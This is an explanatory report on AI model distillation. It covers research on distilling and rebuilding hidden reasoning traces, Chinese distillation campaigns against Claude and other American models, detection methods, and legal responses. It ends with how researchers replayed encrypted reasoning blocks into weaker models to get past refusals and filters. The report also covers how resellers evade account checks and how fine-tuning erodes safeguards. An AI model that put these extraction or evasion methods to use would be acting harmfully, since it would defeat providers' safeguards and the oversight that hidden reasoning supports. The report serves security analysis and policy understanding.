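DeepSeek's comparison suggests that distillation beats reinforcement learning, but that isn't always true. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained a range of small models by each method on the same maths questions, and reinforcement learning alone did better in almost every case. Their result likely differed from DeepSeek's partly because of the teacher. They usually used a 14-billion-weight model that had itself gone through reinforcement learning on similar problems, so students had less to learn from it than from R1.

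Distillation followed by reinforcement learning worked best. Researchers explain why using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. A student that solves a problem on 2 percent of attempts has a pass@1 of 2 percent, but its pass@100 is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. Reinforcement learning can build on the student's occasional correct solutions, but if the student never solves a problem, there is no successful attempt to reinforce.

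Distillation can enable a student to solve some problems that it previously could not solve at all. Cross-entropy becomes very large when the student gives almost no probability to something the teacher often writes. Training therefore spreads the student's probability over all the teacher's approaches, including some that the student can't yet carry out reliably. The student may make more mistakes on its first attempts, but it solves more problems when given many attempts. Reinforcement learning then concentrates the probability on the approaches that work. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found the same effect in a 7-billion-weight model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The distilled model's pass@k was well above its base model's at every k tested, whereas reinforcement learning alone did not extend the range of problems the base model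 could solve.

A distiller with enough computing power would therefore probably use another company's traces as a starting point for its own reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues point out that earlier studies, including tests by the leading laboratories, measured the student straight after distillation. Such tests can underestimate what the distiller gains.

### Rebuilding reasoning that the provider hides

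OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually withhold the full reasoning trace and return a summary of it with the answer. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) tested whether withholding the trace stops a distiller from benefiting from the reasoning. Their method, trace inversion, uses a separate model to write a plausible full trace from the question, the answer and any summary. They trained this inversion model on problems with full traces from an open model, then applied it to the answers of a teacher whose traces were hidden. A student can learn from the invented trace as long as it leads sensibly to the answer, even if it differs from the real one.

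The researchers first used R1 as the teacher and treated its traces as hidden. Because the traces were actually available, they could compare every kind of training data on the same 7-billion-weight student. The real traces averaged 6,131 tokens and the summaries 432. JEEBench, the second test here, contains physics, chemistry and maths problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges.

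| What the student trained on | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 71.2% | 28.3% |
| R1's answers | 61.0% | 21.6% |
| R1's answers and summaries | 63.0% | 24.0% |
| A weaker open model's answers and traces | 63.2% | 19.7% |
| R1's answers and rebuilt traces | 71.8% | 36.3% |
| R1's answers and real traces | 79.8% | 44.8% |

Training on answers alone made the student worse. It had already learned to show its working on this kind of problem, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on short answers disrupted the habit. Training on rebuilt traces avoided this decline on MATH500 but barely improved on the student's original score. On JEEBench, it raised the score by 8 points, about half the gain from the real traces.

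The size of the gain in the paper's best-known result depends on those baselines. In the March 2026 version, the teacher was GPT-5 mini, a commercial OpenAI model, and the student's MATH500 score went from 56.8 to 77.6 percent. The 56.8 is the score of a student made worse by training on GPT-5 mini's answers and summaries. An untouched student scored 71.2 percent, so the gain over that student was 6.4 points. The May 2026 version used the newer GPT-5.4 mini and reported a rise from 68.4 to 76.0 percent. Its starting figure is for a student trained on answers alone, and the gain over the untouched student is 4.8 points.

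Some of the gain may not come from the commercial model. In the March experiment, the inversion model had learned from a strong open model's traces. A student trained directly on those traces, which are free, scored 79.8 percent, slightly more than a student trained on the traces rebuilt from GPT-5 mini's answers. When the inversion model had learned from a weaker open model instead, a student scored 73.2 percent with the rebuilt traces and 63.2 percent with the weaker model's own traces. Zhang and colleagues expect inversion to be most valuable when the hidden model is much better than any open one. A company trying to catch up with the leading laboratories is in that situation. Cost would not be an obstacle, since 10,000 answers from GPT-5 mini cost about $70.

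Lu, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret*, made a similar comparison with other open teachers and found a smaller advantage for inversion. Training on answers alone gave the student about 46% of the average score it reached with real traces, compared with about 77% for summaries and 79% for traces rebuilt from the summaries. Lu and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but their results agree with Zhang's main findings that answers alone are poor training data and real traces are the best.

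### Are the real traces worth stealing?

If a distiller can rebuild adequate traces, the real ones may help less than their owners fear. Javaheri and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for this. They gave summaries and answers to a weak open model, which expanded them into full-length reasoning without special training. The researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter student on either the expanded summaries or the teacher's real traces. After distillation alone, the real traces gave better results. After reinforcement learning, the difference nearly disappeared on the harder maths tests, and both students did better than one trained without distillation.

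The researchers repeated the test with summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. For the Claude and GPT models, they also had real traces, obtained through a weakness in how providers handle encrypted reasoning. The two kinds of data again led to similar scores. This fits the earlier account of what distillation contributes. A rough trace is enough if it lets the student solve a problem occasionally, because reinforcement learning can improve the student from there.

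In an OpenAI experiment, by contrast, students trained on exact reasoning traces outperformed those trained on high-level summaries, according to O'Shei (2026) in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. OpenAI trained the students on coding and defensive security tasks, by supervised fine-tuning and then a light round of reinforcement learning. It described the experiment on 20 November 2026 in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which argues for protecting exact traces. O'Shei gives no scores to show how large the advantage was.

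These findings don't necessarily conflict. OpenAI's students apparently trained on the unaltered summaries, while Javaheri and colleagues expanded theirs first. A short round of reinforcement learning may also leave differences that a longer one would remove. The subject could matter too, since a weak model can fill in the missing algebra between two steps of a proof but may be unable to guess which of several failed commands led an expert to a software flaw. Javaheri and colleagues tested only maths, on students far smaller than a serious rival would train, though they expect the result to extend to coding.

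For now, summaries seem to offer little protection for mathematical reasoning, and perhaps somewhat more for long technical tasks. OpenAI has a commercial reason to emphasise the value of its reasoning traces, but distillers evidently value them too, since in September 2026 the company reported a coordinated campaign to extract them.

### What distillation cannot supply

A student model needs enough ability of its own to learn from a teacher's answers and reasoning. Zhang and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on R1's real traces. Its MATH500 score rose from 42.1 to 64.4 percent, but its LiveCodeBench score fell from 13.1 to 10.4. They suspect that the long, maths-like reasoning interfered with the model's existing way of writing code. Gudibande and colleagues likewise found that training on general conversations did not give the student the facts it lacked.

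The distiller also has to pay for any further training after distillation. Reinforcement learning takes more computing power than any other part of post-training, and Javaheri and colleagues couldn't afford it for models above 3 billion weights. A teacher's answers also don't include the test environments, training software and failed experiments behind them, which the teacher's developer can reuse for its next model. A company that relies on distillation must therefore keep collecting new answers as the teacher improves, or learn to improve its models on its own.

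### Can a student surpass its teacher?

A student that fitted its teacher perfectly would give the same answers with the same probabilities, including the same mistakes. Cross-entropy loss does not reward the student for doing better than the teacher. In practice, the students above fell short of their teachers. The R1 distillation left a gap of 3 to 9 points, and s1 scored 56.7 percent on AIME, compared with 60.0 percent for its Gemini teacher.

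A distiller that can check answers can train the student only on the teacher's correct solutions. If the teacher solves a problem on 60 percent of attempts, the distiller can discard the failed 40 percent, so the student's examples are better than the teacher's average work. Reinforcement learning after distillation can improve the student further, because it rewards correct answers whether or not they resemble the teacher's.

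A student can also start out more capable than its teacher. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-4 on answers from a much weaker model, at the level of GPT-2. On language tasks, the resulting model performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which was much better than its teacher but worse than GPT-4 fine-tuned on correct answers. The teacher's examples showed GPT-4 which task to do, and GPT-4 used knowledge it already had to do it.

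For the same reason, a student's improvement doesn't prove that it learned much from a particular teacher. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained open American models on financial reasoning. A model that learned from its own outputs scored the same as one that learned from a more advanced Chinese model.

### Whether safeguards carry over

Anthropic warns in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that distillation copies a model's capabilities "without creating proportionally robust safeguards", and the Frontier Model Forum shares this concern. This is partly because some safeguards lie outside the model. Providers screen requests with filters, have staff investigate suspicious accounts and can close those accounts. Training a student on the model's answers cannot reproduce these safeguards.

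A teacher's tendency to refuse dangerous requests could pass to a student if the training data contain refusals. Gudibande and colleagues found some evidence of this when their imitation models, trained on a broad mix of ChatGPT conversations, became less likely than the base model to produce toxic text. But a rival that wants coding or maths ability collects worked solutions, which rarely include refusals.

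Training on a teacher's answers can even weaken safeguards the student already has. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a chat version of Llama 2 on harmless sets of instructions and answers. One of these sets, Alpaca, consisted of text from an OpenAI model, so training on it was a form of distillation. Both models became more willing to comply with harmful requests, although nothing in the data encouraged this.

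Yu and colleagues at the AI company CTGT tested whether another kind of restriction transfers. Their teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored 45 points higher on a measure of censorship for questions sensitive in China than for matched questions on other subjects. The students trained on its financial reasoning improved at finance but were no more censored than the original American model. Censorship and safeguards both involve a developer training a model to avoid certain subjects, though censorship isn't a safeguard in Anthropic's sense. Other experiments have found that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from seemingly unrelated data, so training on a narrow subject doesn't guarantee that only the intended skill transfers.

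## The distillation campaigns against Claude and other American models, 2024 to 2026

Since early 2025, American AI companies have accused Chinese rivals of collecting their models' answers in bulk and training on them. The companies' accounts are fairly convincing about who sent the requests, but contain much less information about how far the training improved the rivals' models. The US government has made claims about that improvement that go beyond the published evidence.

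### The first accusations

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and its performance surprised many people in the American industry. The Financial Times and Bloomberg soon reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had found signs that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's models to improve its own. According to The Decoder's summary of the reports, the two companies had blocked suspicious accounts.

Three American developers published further allegations in February 2026. In a memo to the House committee that investigates the Chinese Communist Party, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories' work, TechInformed reported. According to Just Security, OpenAI also told the committee that DeepSeek's employees had found ways around its access restrictions. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its models' reasoning but, CNAS notes, did not explicitly identify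 the culprits.

The most detailed account was Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February. It describes three campaigns, which together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to carry out more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. (An exchange is a request and the model's answer to it.)

The company MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of them. It mainly wanted Claude's skill at agentic coding, in which a model works through a programming task on its own using software tools. Anthropic discovered the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new version of Claude during the campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

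Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, had more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude. The exchanges covered coding, data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

DeepSeek's campaign was much smaller, at over 150,000 exchanges. DeepSeek asked Claude for step-by-step reasoning and had it grade answers against a list of criteria. Such grades can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, so a student model can improve without imitating any of Claude's text. DeepSeek also asked for politically safe alternatives to questions about subjects such as dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

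Anthropic attributed all three campaigns with "high confidence". It compared IP addresses, request metadata and the infrastructure behind the accounts, and in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. The metadata in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff, and the metadata in DeepSeek's requests led to particular researchers. The timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted its public product plans. Security teams normally use this kind of evidence to identify intruders, but outsiders would need Anthropic's logs to check it.

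### Larger campaigns in 2026

Anthropic's bans did not end the activity. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report from September, describes further campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gives counts for five of them:

| Company | Period counted | Exchanges with Claude | Main use, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Collecting reasoning to train its Qwen models |
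| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Answering its own customers and saving some exchanges for training |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | The same |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Cleaning up reasoning it had already collected, and grading answers |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Turning its users' saved sessions into training data |

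These counts total about 190 million exchanges, roughly twelve times the February figure. The sum is a rough guide at best, because the counts cover very different periods. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, for example, but its daily rate was more than three times as high.

The number of exchanges is also higher than the number of Claude's answers that became training examples. In most of its requests, Zhipu asked Claude to clean text the company already had. Moonshot and DeepSeek used many of Claude's answers to serve customers, and Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of them.

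Alibaba's campaign was the largest that Anthropic had measured. At its peak, more than 3,500 accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Alibaba also had Claude help with its AI research, including the software environments used to train its models by reinforcement learning. That work saved engineering time whether or not any of it became training data.

The other two companies, SenseTime and MiniMax, used a market in second-hand conversations. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had obtained them from services that sit between users and Claude. MiniMax set up a reselling service through a shell company with no visible link to MiniMax. Anthropic infers that the service's purpose is to harvest conversations, because it offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own.

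### Customers whose requests went to Claude

Moonshot and DeepSeek collected some of their distillation material by passing their own customers' requests to Claude. A person who typed a question into Moonshot's Kimi could receive Claude's answer under Kimi's name. Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period. DeepSeek did the same with selected customers who used certain coding tools. Xiaomi answered its users with its own model but later replayed their sessions through Claude.

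The forwarded requests contained names, email addresses, company documents and working passwords. An engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company exposed code and live credentials from several major companies while using Kimi to build an internal system. An IT operator working with data from a Russian government agency exposed credentials for one of the agency's databases through DeepSeek. Anthropic believes these customers were probably unaware that their requests were being forwarded, although it doesn't know whether Moonshot notified its customers.

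Encrypting the connection to Kimi or DeepSeek couldn't have protected the requests, because the company that decrypted each one also forwarded it. Anthropic's investigators could then read them too, and publicly described some.

### Why account checks and regional blocks failed

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. Enforcing this rule requires knowing who is really using an account. A provider can check where requests seem to come from, whose name is on the account and who pays. A reseller in a permitted country can appear to pass all these checks and then send the answers to someone in a forbidden one. People in the trade call these resellers "transfer stations", and many of them rely on false identities and stolen payment cards. Most of the accounts that Moonshot used to forward its customers' requests appeared to be in Singapore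 and Japan.

Banning individual accounts achieves little, because the reseller replaces them. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. After Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group of accounts.

Limits on each account's use have a similar weakness. The February campaigns averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account (16 million across 24,000 accounts), a total that a programmer who uses Claude every day could easily reach. Alibaba used its accounts more heavily, at up to about 850 exchanges per account per day. But a legitimate business that automates tasks can also send hundreds of requests a day, so a strict limit would inconvenience paying customers.

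Distillers can also go through cloud companies, whose privacy promises may keep Anthropic from seeing a campaign. Another route is through routing services such as OpenRouter, which let software developers reach many companies' models through one API. CNAS warns that these services can present their own credentials to the model's developer, which then sees the router but not the customer.

A rival that buys old transcripts makes no requests to the developer's model. Of the routes described in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026), this one looks hardest to close. The developer may have no reason to suspect the original conversation, since a real customer had it for a real purpose.

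### How providers detect a campaign

Distillation can rarely be identified from a single request, so detecting it depends on comparing accounts. Anthropic became suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of one ordinary-looking request for data analysis tens of thousands of times.

CNAS groups the useful signals into four kinds:

- The prompts and answers, which may be repetitive or concentrate on skills that are valuable for training.
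- The identity behind the account, including its age and payment method.
- The network from which the requests arrive.
- Behaviour over time, such as a sudden move to a new model on the day of its release.

No single signal is conclusive, since two strangers may well send similar coding questions. But if two accounts also share a payment method and send synchronised requests, as DeepSeek's did, it is much more likely that the same operator runs both.

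Anthropic uses classifiers to estimate whether a group of requests belongs to a distillation campaign. It also tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation so that it can act against all of them at once. When it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, it can require the account holder to prove their identity, and it bans those who don't. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA, and FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions with implausibly heavy use. They also advise companies to alter their answers to suspected distillers.

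Companies have to pool what they know because each sees only part of a campaign. A distiller who spreads requests for one OpenAI model across OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon may look unremarkable to each. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. However, CNAS reports that privacy rules and other legal constraints make it hard for developers to share live signals.

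By autumn 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI were reporting progress. In October, Anthropic cited early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 percent. 杨 (2026) explains in *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%*, published on the Chinese technology site DoNews, that this figure refers to reasoning tokens in particular. Anthropic put the false-positive rate of the safeguards that protect Claude's reasoning below 0.1 percent. If that rate applies to individual requests, a popular service could still wrongly flag up to 10,000 of every ten million honest requests. Anthropic also reported banning tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation.

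On 20 November, OpenAI said it had been banning thousands of accounts a week, and tens of thousands in some weeks, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese report on the announcement. The number rose sharply over the summer, and OpenAI often removed whole networks together. A high number of bans could mean better detection or simply more fraudulent accounts, so it is hard to treat as a measure of success. OpenAI's stated aim is to make distillers get less material, more slowly and at a higher cost, rather than to stop distillation altogether.

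### Problems with the US government's evidence

In an advisory on 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models. The agencies wrote that the companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, "likely" with the Chinese government's knowledge. The advisory describes distillation as the core of these companies' AI development, a stronger claim than the American models' developers had made. It also names the models that each company allegedly used, but some of those details can't be right.

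The clearest problem concerns DeepSeek. The NSA, CISA, and FBI list twelve models from which DeepSeek supposedly distilled data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month. At least eight of the twelve came out later:

| Model on the agencies' list | Release |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 |
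| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

DeepSeek couldn't have used these models to train the original R1 or V3. The agencies may have had in mind the revised versions of both that DeepSeek released during 2025. But Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 didn't come out until August or September, after the period in which the distillation supposedly took place, so either the dates or the list must be wrong. The error doesn't rule out that DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models for R1, since GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available early enough. But it makes the advisory a poor source on which models were used to train which.

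The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. Training on the model's answers doesn't require a fraudulent account and isn't adversarial distillation in the usual sense.

In July 2026, the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. Anthropic had launched Fable 5, then its most capable generally available model, on 9 June, and K3 followed within weeks. The agencies repeated the accusation in their advisory.

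The schedule is tight but possible. MiniMax needed only a day to redirect its requests to a new Claude model, and fine-tuning a model on collected answers takes far less time than pre-training one. Fable 5 could therefore have contributed to the last stages of K3's training. It couldn't have supplied the abilities K3 had already gained from months of earlier work, though Moonshot might have distilled older Claude models during that time.

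Anthropic's September report offers little support for the claim. It covers activity up to August and attributes more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, but describes the campaigns as targeting Claude's Opus models. The report mentions one distillation case that involved Fable, apparently Zhipu's. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills, found that its safeguards got in the way, and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. The government may have information that Anthropic lacked or chose not to publish, and statistical tests of K3's answers are separate evidence. The published record of requests alone supports the claim that Moonshot distilled Claude much more strongly than the claim that it distilled Fable 5.

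### How much the rivals gained

The February campaigns involved enough text to matter. Nathan Lambert estimated that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, or roughly 9,400 to 25,000 per exchange. CNAS compares his estimate with the 6.4 billion tokens that the research group Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used for R1's supervised fine-tuning. It concludes that even a third of that total would be larger by "orders of magnitude".

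That comparison is too generous. An equal third of Lambert's estimate would be about 8 to 21 times the size of R1's fine-tuning data, but the three companies' shares were far from equal. If exchanges were of similar length in each campaign, MiniMax collected about 120 to 325 billion tokens, Moonshot collected 32 to 85 billion, and DeepSeek collected only 1.4 to 3.8 billion, which is less than R1's fine-tuning data.

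Even DeepSeek's share could have been useful. The s1 paper reports large gains in a model's mathematics from just 1,000 well-chosen reasoning traces, and a few hundred thousand grades could help a company run reinforcement learning on tasks with no simple right answer. Anthropic reports that distillation in its own experiments brought significant gains in coding, reasoning and agentic work with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. But a large Chinese laboratory already has a strong base model and its own reinforcement learning, so such data might add less there than in the experiments.

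Lambert wrote in Interconnects that this was the central question when Anthropic made its accusations in February. Nobody outside the accused companies can answer it directly, but CNAS offers indirect evidence. It argues that these are capable firms in a fiercely competitive market, and that investing so much in distillation would be "a remarkable strategic error" if it didn't work. It also cites an interview in which a former ByteDance engineer appeared to confirm that the practice is widespread. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, has urged Chinese AI companies to end their "reliance on shortcuts", which CNAS interprets as a reference to distillation.

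This evidence suggests that distillation helps but doesn't show by how much. Some of the companies also paid for access to Claude to use it for ordinary engineering or to answer their customers.

Comparing the finished models doesn't settle the matter either. CNAS observes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on software engineering tests than on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Distillation could explain the pattern, because it may transfer practical skills more easily. The pattern could also arise if Chinese companies chose to spend limited computing power on skills that customers pay for.

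How much distillation has helped Chinese laboratories matters for American policy on chips. Anthropic, which supports restrictions on chip exports to China, argues that people wrongly take the laboratories' rapid progress as a sign that the restrictions have failed. In its view, that progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It adds that distilling on this scale requires advanced chips, so the restrictions limit distillation too. Both arguments are plausible, but the first depends on distillation having a large effect, which nobody has measured.

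The agencies' claim that distillation is the "critical core" of Chinese AI development has the same weakness. They infer it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which are evidence of how much the companies wanted the data.

### Replies from China, and the charge of hypocrisy

DeepSeek addressed the suspicions about R1 in its paper on the model, which Nature published in September 2025. The company wrote that it had not deliberately included text from OpenAI's models in the pre-training data for R1's base model. It acknowledged that web pages it had collected contained many answers written by those models, from which its own model could have learned indirectly. This is a reasonable explanation for some resemblance between the two companies' models, given how much AI-written text is online. DeepSeek's explanation doesn't address the later campaigns against Claude, in which Anthropic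 traced requests to DeepSeek's staff.

The Chinese government has responded mainly to the prospect of penalties. Martindale reported that in September 2026 it warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

Some critics outside China think the American companies are in no position to complain. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber and the software engineer and writer Gergely Orosz have pointed out that AI companies built their models on other people's work. Anthropic itself agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. American companies also distill one another's models, and after the February disclosure Fortune (2026) asked where misconduct ends and standard industry practice begins.

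One answer is that the Chinese companies used fraud. Opening thousands of accounts under false names, some with stolen cards, is different from collecting text from a public web page. The fraud is a good reason to condemn the methods, but it doesn't settle whether a company that paid honestly for the same answers would be doing anything wrong beyond breaking a contract. The argument also doesn't distinguish distillers from AI companies that have used pirated books.

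The second answer concerns safety. If a student model acquires its teacher's ability to find software flaws but has weaker safeguards, the public faces the same danger regardless of how the teacher's developer got its training data. The hypocrisy charge doesn't weaken this argument, which depends on how much dangerous ability the student gains.

The critics have a stronger case when developers claim to own what their models have learned. A developer that defends its own training on novels and news articles as fair use can't easily argue that learning from text is theft when a competitor does it. It would need to explain why a model's answers deserve more protection than a novelist's chapters, when American law currently gives them less.

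### What the law can reach

In February, Anthropic accused the companies of breaking its terms of service and regional restrictions, which is mostly a matter of contract. Fortune described the accusation as one of violating "corporate law".

A contract binds only those who accept it. If a laboratory buys access from a reseller, the reseller has accepted Anthropic's terms in the names of fictitious customers, and the laboratory may never have accepted them. A company that buys transcripts from a data vendor is even further removed from the contract. Anthropic can close the accounts involved, but to recover damages it would have to connect the laboratory to them, prove a loss and collect from a company whose assets are mostly in China.

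Copyright offers little help because an AI system can't be an author, and OpenAI and Anthropic assign whatever rights they have in an answer to the customer who asked for it. Trade-secret law might cover hidden reasoning, but the owner would struggle to prove that particular outputs led to a competitor's abilities, according to 虎嗅网's *对抗性蒸馏”成新风险，美国拟立法打击AI“薅羊毛* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site. Prosecutors also have little chance of bringing suspects abroad to trial under the federal anti-hacking statute, according to the same analysis. That problem would also affect charges over stolen cards and false identities, which are crimes regardless of one's view of distillation.

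Because of these difficulties, American officials have turned to national security powers. On 23 April 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued National Security and Technology Memorandum 4 (NSTM-4). It states that foreign entities, mainly in China, are running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. According to CNAS, the memorandum previews steps to help companies defend themselves and to hold the foreign entities accountable. Such a memorandum guides the government's own work and doesn't make distillation a crime.

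The proposed Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, would go further by directing the government to identify, punish and deter the companies responsible. It relies on export controls and sanctions, which can cut a foreign company off from American suppliers without a trial. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on 22 April. In July, 虎嗅网 reported that the House had passed it, but may have been referring to the committee's vote. As of November, OpenAI was still calling on Congress to legislate, according to 新智元.

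The bill targets "entities of concern", so contracts would still largely govern distillation between American companies. Sanctions might not deter a company that has its government's backing, and several of the accused already have limited access to American chips. Sanctions would also do little to prevent indirect distillation. Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, so once one of them has distilled Claude, others can train on its model without sending Anthropic any requests.

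## Encrypted reasoning at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and how it was read

The Chinese companies that collected Claude's answers also wanted its reasoning, and the NSA, CISA, and FBI list reasoning extraction among the more advanced distillation tactics. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google encrypt their models' reasoning, but in 2026 academic researchers and distillers read some of it without breaking the encryption. The providers' servers decrypted it for them because they didn't check whose reasoning it was or which conversation it came from.

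### Why providers hide reasoning and then send it to the customer

Providers hide reasoning traces mainly to keep them from distillers, but *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) also describes a safety reason. Developers train models to keep dangerous details out of their answers but hesitate to train the reasoning the same way. A model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning might learn to write it regardless of what it does next, which would make the trace less useful for detecting misbehaviour. The reasoning may therefore contain things that the developer doesn't want users to see.

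A model often needs its reasoning later. Suppose a programmer asks a model to fix a bug. The model reasons about the problem, then sends the programmer's software a command to run a test. The test result arrives in a new request, and without its earlier reasoning the model might have to work out the problem again.

Many API services keep no record of a conversation between requests, so the customer's software sends the whole conversation back each time. This saves the provider storage and suits customers who don't want the provider to retain their data. Instead of storing the reasoning trace, the provider encrypts it and sends it to the customer as a block of unreadable text, usually with a readable summary. The customer's software returns the block with the next request, and the server decrypts it for the model.

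### How authenticated encryption works

The blocks use authenticated encryption with associated data, or AEAD, which hides a message and also detects changes to it. It takes a key K, a nonce N, some associated data A and the message P, and produces a ciphertext C and a tag T:

(C, T) = Encrypt(K, N, A, P)

The key is a number that only the provider has. The nonce is a number that the provider uses only once with that key, and it doesn't have to be secret. Many AEAD schemes use the two to generate a stream of random-looking digits, which they add to the message digit by digit.

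Suppose the message is 4 1 7 and the stream is 9 5 2. Adding them digit by digit and dropping any tens gives the ciphertext 3 6 9. The server can use the key to generate the same stream and subtract it to recover 4 1 7. To anyone without the key, 3 6 9 could stand for any three digits.

The nonce makes the stream different each time. If the server reused the stream 9 5 2 for the message 4 3 7, the ciphertext would be 3 8 9. Anyone who compared it with 3 6 9 could tell that the two messages differ by 2 in the middle digit and match elsewhere.

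Hiding the message doesn't prevent tampering. A customer who changes the ciphertext from 3 6 9 to 4 6 9 changes the decrypted message from 4 1 7 to 5 1 7, even without knowing the key. The server prevents this with the tag, a short checksum it calculates from the key, nonce, ciphertext and associated data. When a block comes back, the server calculates the tag again and rejects the block if the two tags differ. A customer without the key can't work out the correct tag for an altered block.

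Associated data is information that the tag protects but the encryption doesn't hide, such as the model's name or the format version. A provider can use it to record where a block belongs. If the associated data included the customer's account number, for example, the server could reject the block when another account sent it.

Without such a record, the tag proves only that the provider made the block and that nobody has changed it. A customer can still copy a genuine block into a conversation where it doesn't belong, which cryptographers call a replay.

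### Matthew Green's warning

On 29 May 2026, the cryptographer Matthew Green reported in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, on Cryptography Engineering, that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted replayed blocks of encrypted reasoning. He had become curious about the blocks after an error message mentioned a "signature" in Claude's reasoning. Neither company had published the details of its encryption, so he experimented. The blocks grew longer when a model reasoned more, and altering the encrypted part always produced an error, as it would with authenticated encryption (AEAD).

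The servers accepted unaltered blocks even when Green sent them back in the wrong order, in another conversation or from another account. OpenAI also accepted blocks that a different OpenAI model had produced. Green concluded that each company was probably using a single key for all its customers. This was a concern for customers who had asked the companies not to retain their data, because one rarely changed key protected everyone's reasoning.

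In one test, a model reasoned about a social security number. Green replayed the block from a different account, and the number appeared in the new conversation though he hadn't asked for it, which showed that the model could read the replayed reasoning. But when he told the model in the original conversation to keep information secret, replaying the block usually didn't reveal it. Green couldn't turn the flaw into a serious attack and hoped that someone else would try.

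Green also found a leak that better handling of the blocks wouldn't fix. Encryption hides what a trace contains but not how long it is. If a model reasons longer for one value of a secret than for another, an observer can infer the secret from the length of the block. Green used this to recover secrets he had put in an application's private instructions. The model's response time gave a similar signal, so an attacker might not need the block.

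Green reported both findings to the companies. OpenAI told him it couldn't reproduce them, and he sent his test software too late to change the outcome. Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might add a warning to its documentation. Green thought Anthropic's decision was reasonable, though he advised both companies to stop blocks from working in other conversations and accounts. At that point, the flaw had exposed little beyond what a model would have revealed anyway.

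### The researchers' attack

Panfilov and colleagues built on Green's findings and tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July. None of the three providers had firmly tied its blocks to a user, a conversation or a model. The missing tie to a model was the most damaging.

Providers train their best models to refuse requests for their hidden reasoning, and add filters in case the training fails. Their cheaper models often have weaker protection. The server would decrypt a block of reasoning from one model and pass the text to another, so the researchers could give a strong model's reasoning to a weaker model from the same provider. They then got the weaker model to write it out, which avoided the strong model's refusals.

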